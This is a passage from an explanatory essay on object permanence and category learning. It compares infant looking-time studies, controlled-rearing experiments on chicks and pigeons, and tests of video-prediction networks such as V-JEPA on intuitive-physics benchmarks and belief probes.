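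Margoni and colleagues add that the three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally at the possible and impossible events. If longer looking came from unfinished processing, the infants who failed to habituate should have shown it most. Baillargeon co-authored both this defence and the original experiment, but the pattern still counts against her critics' explanation.

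The largest body of evidence concerns the method more than this experiment. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It compared how long infants looked at unexpected and expected events, and separately compared looking at a new but expected event with looking at the last familiar one. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event and 1.7 seconds longer at the new but expected one, which are modest effects of 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations. Corrections for possible publication bias lowered the effect for unexpected events to between 0.17 and 0.23.

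Infants who habituated faster responded more to visual novelty but no more to unexpected events, while younger infants responded more to unexpected events but no more to visual novelty. If both effects were responses to novelty, the same factors should predict them, so looking times in such experiments probably reflect more than visual change. The analysis cannot confirm the drawbridge result itself, because the data do not include the 1985 study and many of the studies concern people's goals instead of physical objects.

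Longer looking in a single experiment does not necessarily mean that an infant's expectation was violated. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when an object was new and when someone had secretly switched it. Only social looking distinguished the two, increasing more after the switch. Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should give up the violation-of-expectation method because it needs too many doubtful assumptions, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it.

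Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, propose a middle position, in which young infants perceive an object as persisting only when several visual cues combine, and need fewer cues as they get older. On this view, object permanence begins as a limited perceptual ability rather than a general belief about objects. Either way, a five-month-old has watched people and things disappear and return thousands of times, so even a perfect looking-time experiment at that age could not show how the infant came to expect objects to persist.

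### Chicks that had never seen an object hide

Chicks can walk soon after hatching, and they imprint, which means they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore control everything a chick sees and then let it search. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, earlier studies found that chicks as young as two days old could solve some tasks with completely hidden objects but not others. They had trouble using a ball's direction of motion to predict where it would stop, and they often did better when the goal was a social companion.

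Wood and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them to chambers with a monitor on each of two opposite walls. The only object was a red, three-lobed shape that moved around a virtual room on the monitors. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and does not behave like an object. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days in these chambers, where nothing ever passed in front of anything else.

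Testing took the next six days. When a chick approached its object, two virtual screens rose from the floor, one on each side. In object-movement trials, the object then moved behind one of them. In invisible-displacement trials, a screen slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back to the side with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while cameras recorded where the chick stood.

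In the first minute, all eight chicks spent reliably more time near the correct screen in object-movement trials, as did seven of the eight in invisible-displacement trials. They therefore remembered the location for at least about a minute, though their preference weakened in the second minute. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, which makes its individual preference very clear.

### Chicks in a world without permanence

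The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. For four days, an object repeatedly moved behind one of two screens, and after up to 20 seconds the screens dropped to reveal it. The object was always behind the screen it had entered for four chicks raised in a "natural" world, and always behind the opposite screen for four others raised in an "unnatural" world. Its location was perfectly predictable in both worlds, and each chick saw thousands of examples. The screens never dropped during the tests, so the chicks could not learn from the tests where the object was.

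All eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind. The chicks from the unnatural world behaved almost exactly like the others, even though they had seen thousands of hidden "teleportations" and had never seen an object reappear normally from behind a screen.

The samples were very small, with eight chicks in each experiment and only four per condition in the second. If each chick had been equally likely to prefer either screen, all four from the unnatural world would have preferred the natural one with probability $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. The many trials per bird only partly make up for this, because they show how these four chicks behaved but not how much chicks vary. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the unnatural world.

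The resistance to evidence also has a limit. Wood and colleagues cite *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence* (Prasad, Wood and Wood, 2019) for the finding that chicks develop impaired permanence if the objects they grow up with move discontinuously in plain view. In the unnatural world, by contrast, the object jumped only while out of sight and moved smoothly whenever the chick could see it. A chick could also turn away and find the object still in the room when it turned back. So even this world contained plenty of evidence that objects persist and move continuously, although none of it came from objects behind a screen.

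### Retinal waves and spike timing

Wood and colleagues suggest that the bias develops before hatching, through a combination of retinal waves and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity described earlier, resemble objects in that they are bounded patches that hold together and move along connected paths. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a learning rule that strengthens or weakens the connection between two neurons according to when each one fires.

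Suppose a wave crosses three neighbouring points on the retina in order. Neurons that respond to each point fire just before those that respond to the next, so the connections from each group to the next grow stronger. After many waves in many directions, activity at one point will prepare the neurons for nearby points to respond, but not those for distant points. The network is then biased towards continuous motion, although it has never received an image. If a critical period then ended and these connections became hard to change, later evidence would have little effect.

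Wood and colleagues cite simulations showing that waves and this learning rule can together give a network useful starting points for visual tasks. Consistent with this, Pandey and colleagues found that transformers grouped objects by shape after training on simulated waves. But the proposal explains continuous motion better than continued existence, because a retinal wave never passes behind anything. A full explanation also needs a mechanism that keeps the object's representation active after its image has gone. The chick experiments did not alter the waves, so they do not test the proposal directly.

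### Rival readings

The blog post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* offers the hunch that chicks do not learn object permanence, either before or after hatching. The optic tectum, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian superior colliculus, may keep a map of the locations of things worth approaching. It would update the map from what the bird sees and shift each entry along with any visible motion. When an object goes behind a screen, its entry would stay there, and if the screen moved, the entry would move with it. If evolution built this algorithm, seeing objects teleport thousands of times would not change it, and "inductive bias" would be the wrong term because the system does not learn.

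A fixed algorithm of this kind explains both experiments. It less obviously explains why chicks that saw objects visibly jump searched badly. But chicks also need to see smooth motion to develop normal object recognition, so those birds may have searched badly because they could not recognise the object they were meant to find.

Simpler habits could also explain some of the results. A chick that goes to where it last saw its object would pass the object-movement trials and choose the natural screen in the second experiment. It would fail the invisible-displacement trials, where it last saw the object in the middle. But only the correct screen moved in those trials, so a chick that stayed near whatever had just moved would pass them. Moving the empty screen as well would test whether chicks rely on this habit.

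A commenter on the post suggests instead that an animal may keep looking where an object ought to be, even after repeated errors. If so, the chicks in the unnatural world might have learned where the object would reappear but still gone to where it vanished. Their position shows where they searched, but not necessarily where they expected the object to be. Their reactions when the screens dropped might have shown what they expected.

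### What "innate" can mean here

By Spelke's definition, an ability is innate if it works at the first informative encounter with the things it applies to. Whether chicks meet this test depends on which encounters count as informative. If only hiding events count, the first experiment is good but not conclusive evidence for innateness, because the analysis pools trials from several days instead of isolating the first. If seeing any moving object counts, the chicks had four days of relevant experience before testing, and the harm done by visible jumps suggests that such experience matters.

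The evidence supports only the claim that chicks can search for hidden objects in the right place without first seeing objects hide and reappear, and that four days of contrary hiding events do not stop them. This ability could come from a fixed circuit, from learning from retinal waves, or even from rapid learning from visible motion that soon becomes hard to reverse. Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint that the word "innate" leaves development unexplained therefore has some merit. Wood and colleagues also leave open how far the result extends to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly, as humans do.

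## Object permanence in video-prediction networks

The chick experiments measured only behaviour. With a network, researchers can also examine internal activity and decide how much knowledge about objects to build in before it processes any video. When a ball rolls behind a screen, it disappears from the image, so a network can predict its return only if it still represents the ball internally. Designers can build in this ability by giving the network a list of objects that keeps an entry for each object while it is out of sight. They can also train a general-purpose predictor on video and check whether it develops an equivalent.

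### Building objects into the model

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, took the first approach with a system called ADEPT. One part of it outlines the objects in each frame and describes them crudely, as thin slabs if they look like screens and as ellipsoids otherwise. The other part uses a physics engine, like those in video games, to work out where each object should go next. ADEPT tracks many slightly different versions of the scene at once, called particles. Each particle $m$ has a weight $w^{(m)}$ that reflects how well it has fitted the video so far. If $s_t^{(m)}$ is that particle's version of the scene, the probability of the next observation $o_t$ is approximately

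$$p(o_t \mid o_{<t}) \approx \sum_{m} w_t^{(m)}\, p\left(o_t \mid s_t^{(m)}\right)$$

The surprise score of a video is the highest value that $-\log p(o_t \mid o_{<t})$ reaches at any moment.

When a ball goes behind a screen, the particles still contain it and the physics engine keeps it moving. Its absence from the image barely affects how well the particles fit it, since the screen would hide the ball anyway. If the screen then drops and the ball isn't there, the particles fit the image badly. Under an ordinary physics engine, this would be practically impossible and the tracking could break down, so ADEPT lets objects appear, vanish or change velocity spontaneously with a very low probability. If that probability were one in a thousand, a vanished ball would score $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9, while a ball that reappeared when expected would score close to zero.

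The test videos followed eight scenarios based on infant research, including the drawbridge, and used objects that had not appeared in training. ADEPT distinguished impossible events from possible ones in all eight, at rates similar to adults', while networks without explicit objects did not. Explicit objects and approximate physics are therefore enough to produce human-like judgments in these scenes. But ADEPT can't show how a learner acquires object permanence, because its designers wrote object persistence into its rules.

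PLATO, a model from 2022, has less built in. It compresses each object in a frame into a short code and gives each object its own memory, then learns to predict the next codes from these memories and from how the objects interact. Its memory can retain a hidden ball, but it has to learn from video what should happen to the ball while it is hidden. Its prediction errors were higher for impossible events than for possible ones on all five physical concepts in its test set, and training on 28 hours of video was enough to produce this effect. Comparison networks with one code for the whole scene did much worse, even when they had more adjustable weights. However, the data set supplied the outline of every object and matched the outlines from frame to frame, so PLATO did not have to discover objects or track them while they were visible.

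### Learning from video without built-in objects

V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta, has no list of objects and no separate memory for each one. Its encoder, a vision transformer, turns a video into features, with one set of numbers for each small patch of the image over two frames. Training hides large blocks of the video, and a second network, the predictor, fills in the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. If $V_C$ is the visible part and $\bar{V}_C$ the hidden part, training minimises

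$$\left\lVert p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_C)\big) - f_{\theta^{\mathrm{EMA}}}(\bar{V}_C) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the encoder and $p_\phi$ is the predictor. The target features come from $f_{\theta^{\mathrm{EMA}}}$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's own. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the encoder discard unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. A prediction about a hidden ball would have to appear in the features for the place where the ball should be.

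*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA. The encoder receives a few frames, the predictor produces features for the frames that follow, and the surprise score is the distance between the predicted features and those of the real frames. To compare a possible video with an impossible one, the researchers averaged this score over each video. V-JEPA passes if the average is higher for the impossible video.

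Of the three benchmarks used to test V-JEPA, IntPhys and GRASP show simulated scenes and InfLevel-lab shows real ones. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, compared with 50% for guessing. On object permanence alone, a smaller version averaged 85.7%, 70.7% and 72.1% on the same benchmarks, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 55%. Training did not reliably improve results on collisions, or on solidity in either benchmark that tested it. V-JEPA may therefore have learned that objects persist without learning that they block one another, and the drawbridge experiment requires both.

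VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels instead of features, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that combine video with language. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 suggests that predicting features helps, although V-JEPA also learned from different videos. The comparison with the language models is less informative because they took a different test, in which they had to say in words which video broke the laws of physics. Their developers have also since replaced both models.

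Choosing between two matched videos is easier than judging one by itself. The table gives error rates for videos in which an object appears or vanishes behind a screen. These rates are based on the highest prediction error in each video instead of the average, and guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| | Two matched videos | One video at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Larger V-JEPA | 8.2% | 28.1% |
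| Smaller V-JEPA | 35.4% | 47.8% |
| People | 15.0% | 30.0% |

The larger V-JEPA did about as well as people, who also found these videos hard. The smaller one performed close to chance when judging a single video. When pairs were compared by average error, both versions got fewer than 2% of them wrong. A high score on pairs therefore does not imply that a network can recognise an impossible event without a matched video for comparison.

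### What V-JEPA needed to learn

V-JEPA's performance depended heavily on its training videos. It stayed close to chance after training only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something. It did better with videos of activities such as basketball, and best with HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials with about 15 years of footage. Yet 128 hours from this collection were enough for more than 70% accuracy on every property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network processed those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The result shows that V-JEPA can learn these properties from a small amount of varied footage, but it doesn't show whether the network could do so with much less training.

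The pattern of hidden patches mattered less. Hiding patches at random, instead of in large blocks, lowered IntPhys accuracy by about 5 points, although it lowers V-JEPA's accuracy in recognising actions by about 20. Hiding the end of every clip as well, to make the network practise predicting the future, slightly reduced IntPhys accuracy. A version with 115 million weights still scored over 85%.

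Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need built-in core knowledge to learn intuitive physics. That follows if V-JEPA's scores reflect real expectations about objects. This is uncertain because the scores changed little when the network received only two frames and predicted the next 14, almost two seconds of video. If a ball was still visible in those two frames, the network could predict from what it had just seen. The researchers suspected V-JEPA might do worse if a ball appeared early in a longer stretch and then went out of sight, but they did not test this.

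### Harder tests and newer models

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,416 videos, with realistic lighting, objects that stay hidden for longer and, in many scenes, a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or is clear, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Each outcome is possible with one path and impossible with the other, so a network whose prediction error is always higher for one of the outcomes gets only half of the videos right.

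V-JEPA fell from 98.3% on the original IntPhys to 53.8% on the new videos. Cosmos, a network that predicts the next piece of a video, fell from 85.4% to 49.4%. The best model, V-JEPA 2, is a later version of V-JEPA trained on far more video, and it scored 57.5%. People got 96.4% right, even though they judged the videos one at a time. Object permanence was among the easier properties for V-JEPA, which scored 63% with fixed cameras and 68% with moving ones, but people were almost perfect at both. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the greater demand on short-term memory is one reason for the low scores. The scenes are also more complex, so these results don't establish which change caused the drop.

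V-JEPA may have been trained on the wrong kind of video, since infants do not learn from edited tutorials. To test this, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained it on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison networks scored between 52% and 54%, including V-JEPA 2, which had been trained on over a million hours of video. Su and colleagues argue that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that networks may also need information about an agent's own movements, which children get when they handle things.

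The proposal is plausible, but the experiment can't provide much support for it, because a test on which every network scores close to chance can't show which training videos work better. The original IntPhys would be more informative, since V-JEPA did well on it after training on 128 hours of tutorials. The children's videos are also only a small sample of what a child sees, since an infant who is awake for ten hours a day has 472 hours of visual experience in less than seven weeks.

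Newer models that generate video allow a different test, because they have to show what happens next. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 kinds of animated scene about hidden or solid objects. They gave 14 models the first half of an animation with a written description, and 20 people compared the results in pairs. Some errors were failures of object permanence. In one scene, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 showed four coming out the other end. In another, a ball lay under one of three cups on a turntable. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but lifted the cup that had moved into the ball's old position.

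The two highest-rated models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, came from commercial developers. A model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on 1.5 million examples of these kinds of scene ranked third. Its rating implies that people would prefer it to the next-best model that also continues existing videos about 78% of the time. It handled both the balls and the cups correctly. Training on hidden objects probably helped, but the other models also had different architectures, and none had been trained on these scenes. The ratings are relative and combine permanence with realistic motion and fidelity to the description, so they do not measure how often any model gets a hidden object right.

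### Reading the prediction for a hidden ball

A surprise score reduces a whole video to one number, and many things can raise it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, instead examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the exact place where an object should be. They made pairs of simple animations, or "worlds", in which a ball moves along a row. At a certain moment it either continues or vanishes, and the two worlds are identical except in the strip along the ball's path. They hid this strip from then on and had the predictor fill in its features, $\hat{z}$. They also let the encoder process each complete world, which gave them the features of the strip with the ball, $z_{\text{present}}$, and without it, $z_{\text{absent}}$. Their measure is

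$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

A positive value means the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. Xie and Alanwar call this a belief probe, though it measures only what the prediction resembles. They took a reading every two frames (0.27 seconds) and calculated the share of 60 scenes in which the value was positive.

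A prediction could resemble the ball by accident, so the researchers repeated the test without ever drawing a ball. The table shows the results for ViT-H, one of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2, grouped by time since the ball was last visible.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 3% |
| Same test, no ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
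| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 42% | 52% |
| Same test, no ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Moving ball, most of the image hidden | 100% | 87% | 95% | 87% | 90% |

With the rest of the image visible, the predictor lost a moving ball after a single step. The other two sizes gave similar results. The predictor kept a stationary ball longer, but still did worse than if it had copied its last view, which would have resembled the ball in about 98% of scenes.

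The last row is an important exception. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of the image hidden, so a test that leaves nearly everything visible is unlike what it was trained on. When Xie and Alanwar also hid a random 90% of the surroundings and showed the ball approaching for 2.1 seconds, ViT-H kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. They hypothesize that the predictor normally fills a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same moment, and uses earlier frames only when those surroundings are missing. Letting the ball reappear at the end of the clip changed the prediction only for the step just before it reappeared, which fits this hypothesis, but they did not isolate the cause.

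### Information that the predictor does not use

A simple classifier trained on the encoder's features determined with 100% accuracy whether the ball was in view, even when the ball had a radius of only four pixels. A closed box is a better test of hidden objects. When a box closed over the ball and moved on, a classifier used the encoder's features for the box to determine whether it contained the ball, with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this does not show that it can retain information about the ball from one clip to the next.

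The predictor made little use of this information. When the box opened after half a second, the predictor's output for the inside resembled the ball in 5% of scenes, and when it opened later, in almost none. Xie and Alanwar also applied a classifier trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output. The classifier detected a ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that, so the gap between the encoder and the predictor does not come from testing them with different methods.

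The prediction did retain a trace of the ball, however. On a scale where 0 is the world without the ball and 1 is the world with it, the prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. A new classifier trained on the predictor's output could tell these two cases apart almost perfectly. "Lost" therefore means that the prediction is closer to an empty strip than to a ball, even if some trace of the ball remains.

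Networks with other training objectives also did poorly. VideoMAE, the earlier version of the pixel predictor, kept track of the ball only when it was large, and only for about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos predicted that a ball would still be in a stationary box after more than two seconds. When the box moved, Cosmos gave the ball a higher probability than if the box had always been empty, but no higher than if the ball had left the image as the box closed. It had apparently learned to expect a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the box.

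### Training that produces permanence

Further training can produce object permanence in V-JEPA, so neither its architecture nor its practice of predicting features rules it out. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor further on ordinary video, using masks that often began partway through a clip and then hid a region until the end, as a screen would. The predictor then continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one throughout the test. But after 0.8 seconds, its prediction for the moving ball usually matched a scenario in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible.

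In another experiment, the researchers trained the encoder and predictor together, using masks that hid the same region in every frame. This had nearly the opposite effect. The networks kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but mostly lost track of a stationary one. V-JEPA 2's original training had used the same kind of mask, so something else about the new training must have helped, but the experiments do not show what. Together, the experiments show that a network can learn that stationary objects stay in place while hidden without learning that moving objects keep moving, and vice versa.

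The predictor learned to predict objects hidden in containers after 3,000 training steps on simple animations. In these, a ball entered a box, the box later opened, and the predictor had to fill in its contents. Before training, it predicted a ball inside a moving box in 5% of scenes where the box held one, and after training it did so in 100%. For boxes that had never held a ball, the rate stayed at 0%. The test used the same kind of animation as the training, but the predictor still predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes with backgrounds from real video.

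This training also raised the score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether this gain meant that the benchmark measures permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained predictors on similar animations without requiring them to fill in the contents of boxes. In one version the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in each frame.

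| Extra training | Predicts a moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 84.2% |
| Objects move normally | 88% | 94.3% |
| Nothing moves | 18% | 93.8% |
| Objects jump at random | 58% | 88.7% |

None of these predictors reliably predicted that a ball would stay in a closed box, yet all of them improved on IntPhys. Even training on objects that never stayed in one place raised the score by 4.5 points, so part of the gain probably comes from practice with animations. The predictor trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well as the one trained on normal motion, although it usually lost track of a moving ball. The ranking also changed when Xie and Alanwar calculated the IntPhys score by a different rule. Container training did not clearly improve performance on IntPhys 2.

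### Surprise, information and expectation

These experiments separate three easily confused abilities. A network passes a surprise test if its prediction error is higher for impossible videos than for possible ones. It has information about a hidden object if a classifier can extract that information from the network's activity. It has an expectation, in the sense relevant to object permanence, if its own prediction for the hidden area includes the object.

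V-JEPA 2 can pass the IntPhys test without the expectation that hidden objects persist. It scored 84.2% but lost track of a moving ball in one step. It also has information about the ball in the closed box, but this information hardly affects its prediction. Xie and Alanwar trained a network that has the expectation but fails the test. They added images of coins to videos of real hands and trained the network to predict whether a coin would be there when a closed hand reopened. The first version learned a shortcut and predicted a coin in any hand that had held one, even if someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed. After they changed the training, the network told these cases apart in a small set of new videos, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

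Prediction error is also a poor stand-in for human surprise in more natural videos. When Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks, its error followed the amount of movement rather than the moments people had rated as surprising. A high score on a surprise test is therefore weak evidence that a network represents hidden objects as people do. The belief probe is more direct, but its evidence comes mostly from one family of networks and very simple animations. The result for ViT-H also shows how much the answer can depend on how researchers test the network.

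A chick that walks to the correct screen comes closer to showing an expectation than a network with a high surprise score, because the chick has to use its information about the hidden object. The container-trained predictor seems to share the chicks' resistance to contrary evidence. When the end of the clip showed that the ball's path was empty, it still predicted a ball in the hidden part in at least 65% of scenes for 1.6 seconds. For the predictor trained on ordinary video with screen-like masks, that share fell to 5% after 0.8 seconds.

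But the two kinds of resistance are different. Wood and colleagues gave their chicks thousands of contrary examples while they were still able to learn. The network's weights were fixed, so a single contrary clip could change its prediction but not teach it anything. A fair comparison would continue training the network on balls that vanish behind screens and measure how soon it stopped predicting that they would reappear. The chicks also searched correctly without ever having seen an object hide, whereas the network learned its expectation from thousands of examples of objects hiding. If training on vanishing balls removed that expectation as quickly as the earlier training had produced it, the network's bias would be much easier to override than the chicks'.

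## Category learning from the same experience as an animal or a child

V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, while the chicks in the object-permanence experiments had seen one object in a nearly empty room. When two such learners generalise differently, the cause could be how they learn, what they have seen, or both. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, argue that comparing an animal with a machine can separate these causes only if both are raised in the same environment. Both also need to take the same test, because otherwise the effect of a difference in the tasks could be mistaken for a difference in how they learn.

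Most experiments on categories in animals and infants had no machine raised alongside them. They do show what a network would have to match.

### Pigeons sorting photographs

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs containing people but not at other photographs, according to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended this work to trees, bodies of water and one particular person. They wanted to study the open-ended variety of natural categories, which most researchers had avoided because it is hard and expensive to bring into a laboratory.

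*Pigeons acquire multiple categories in parallel via associative learning*, by Wasserman, Brooks and McMurray, describes how three pigeons were trained to sort 128 photographs into 16 categories, such as shoes, cakes and dogs. On each trial a bird chose between two symbols, and Audubon reports that the birds were right 65% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The birds also sorted new photographs from the same categories, which is the important test because a pigeon could memorise every photograph it sees in training. Wasserman and colleagues propose that the birds learned by association, as training strengthened the right links between pictures and symbols and perhaps also weakened the wrong ones. They suggest that children may learn words in a similar way.

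The birds also seem to see the members of a category as alike without being rewarded for it. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes an experiment in which pigeons got food for pecking at certain photographs from one category. Early on, they also pecked a lot at other photographs from that category, which never brought food. This generalisation slowly declined as they gained experience.

Pigeons can learn human categories, but they don't always find the same ones easy. *Categorization* reviews an experiment in which eight pigeons sorted striped discs by a rule about one feature, such as stripe width, and eight others had to combine width and tilt. The two groups learned equally fast, whereas people usually learn the one-feature rule faster. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, people learned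 one of two categories of heart scan faster than the other, while the pigeons showed no reliable difference. Success at sorting photographs is therefore weak evidence that a pigeon, or a network, shares our inductive biases.

### Infants' categories at two months

Researchers usually study how infants categorize by measuring where they look. If an infant has seen one cat after another and then looks longer at a dog than at a new cat, the infant has probably grouped the cats together. By about ten months, infants in such studies distinguish everyday categories, while younger ones respond more to overall structure and other visual features. *Relating Infant Fixations to Adult Cortical Activation Patterns* cites a study of how long infants of 4, 10 and 19 months looked at pictures of single objects. The older the infants, the more closely their looking times were related to activity in adults'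 visual cortex.

Looking times can't show whether the brain distinguishes categories before behaviour does. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds with fMRI and obtained usable data from 101 of them, as well as from 44 infants at nine months and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. The researchers used RSA to compare the brain's responses with simple models, such as one that only separates animate from inanimate things.

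Responses in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps adults recognise things, already reflected this division at two months. Their correlation with the model was 0.20 at that age, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. These figures control for the objects' colour, size, elongation and compactness, but not for every visual feature that animals share. In all three age groups, responses to rubber ducks grouped with responses to animals, which suggests that the division depends partly on looking like an animal. The researchers had also chosen the pictures because they produced strong and easily separable responses in adults.

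The results describe an average infant. Individual scans at this age are so noisy that correlations between infants' responses in this area, averaged over all pairs, stayed within about 0.01 of zero. Another area, on the side of the brain, responds to whole objects in adults but showed no consistent pattern at two months. O'Doherty and colleagues take this as evidence that categories don't develop step by step through the visual system, from simple features to complex ones.

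They also compared the scans with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, before and after training. In the early visual areas, the trained network matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, gave similar results to training with labels, although some layers of the self-supervised network matched the infants' ventral cortex better than they matched the adults'.

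A network that learned from a huge number of sharp photographs thus resembles an infant who has had two months of blurred vision. This shows that a learner can get such features from images, but it doesn't show that the infants got them that way. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn these categories within two months or are born with a visual cortex that can already distinguish them. Answering that would require controlling what a learner sees from birth, which is possible only with animals.

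### Chicks that grew up with one object

Pandey and colleagues started from an experiment in which Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that turned back and forth on a screen, through 60 degrees every six seconds. The chicks imprinted on it.

In the second week, the chicks chose between this object and an unfamiliar one on the opposite screen. The familiar object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, and each chick saw each range 14 times. According to Pak and colleagues, the unfamiliar object matched it in size and colour and appeared from the angle at which the chick had always seen its own object. A chick that compared the images point by point would therefore have chosen the unfamiliar object in most trials, but most chicks chose the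 familiar one.

Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains have powerful machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues tested whether a learner could instead acquire this ability from experience in the chicks' chamber. They built a digital twin of the chamber, where a virtual agent moved around and turned its head while its camera recorded 10,000 images for each of the four combinations of object and viewpoint that different chicks had seen. They then trained networks with random starting weights on these images, without labels.

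To test a network, the researchers fixed its weights and trained a classifier on its activity, using labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. They then tested whether the classifier could identify the objects in images from the twelfth range. The table shows how much three convolutional networks gained from training.

| Network and objective | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
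| 4 layers, matching frames close in time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, matching distorted copies (SimCLR) | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, matching distorted copies (SimCLR) | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network began with the most useful features and gained the least from training. Built-in structure and learning can therefore partly substitute for each other, and we can't tell from the final score how much each contributed. More images helped only some objectives. The 10-layer SimCLR network kept improving up to about 20,000 images, while a network that learned by reconstructing its input did not improve with more.

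### Time as a teacher

SimCLR's designers choose which distortions, such as blurring or changed colours, should not alter an image's internal code. A chick has no designer to make this choice, but it sees the world change gradually, so two views a moment apart usually show the same things.

Chicks seem to depend on this. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks that had seen an object move too fast or jerkily failed to recognise it from new views. To give networks the same signal, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers to minimise

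$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the network's code for frame $t$, $s$ measures the similarity of two codes, and $\tau$, which was 0.5, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close codes from distant ones. The sum covers the other frames the network is processing at the same time. The loss falls when a frame's code becomes more like those of the next two frames and less like those of the other frames. Three frames span about 300 milliseconds, roughly as long as neurons keep firing after an image appears.

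All the transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' score, although the smallest did worse than the others. VideoMAE, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of a video, also matched the chicks. A convolutional network with a time-based objective scored 7.3% higher than the transformers with the same objective and 19.6% higher than VideoMAE. The first comparison is better evidence about architecture, because VideoMAE also has a different objective.

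Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers need no more data than a newborn brain. No transformer received more than 80,000 images, equivalent to a little over two hours of looking at ten images per second. But each network went through its images 100 times, for a total of up to eight million presentations. The researchers roughly estimate that a newborn animal takes in about three million images in its first week. Their conclusion holds for the number of different views, but the transformers may have needed more learning steps.

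### What the labelled test adds

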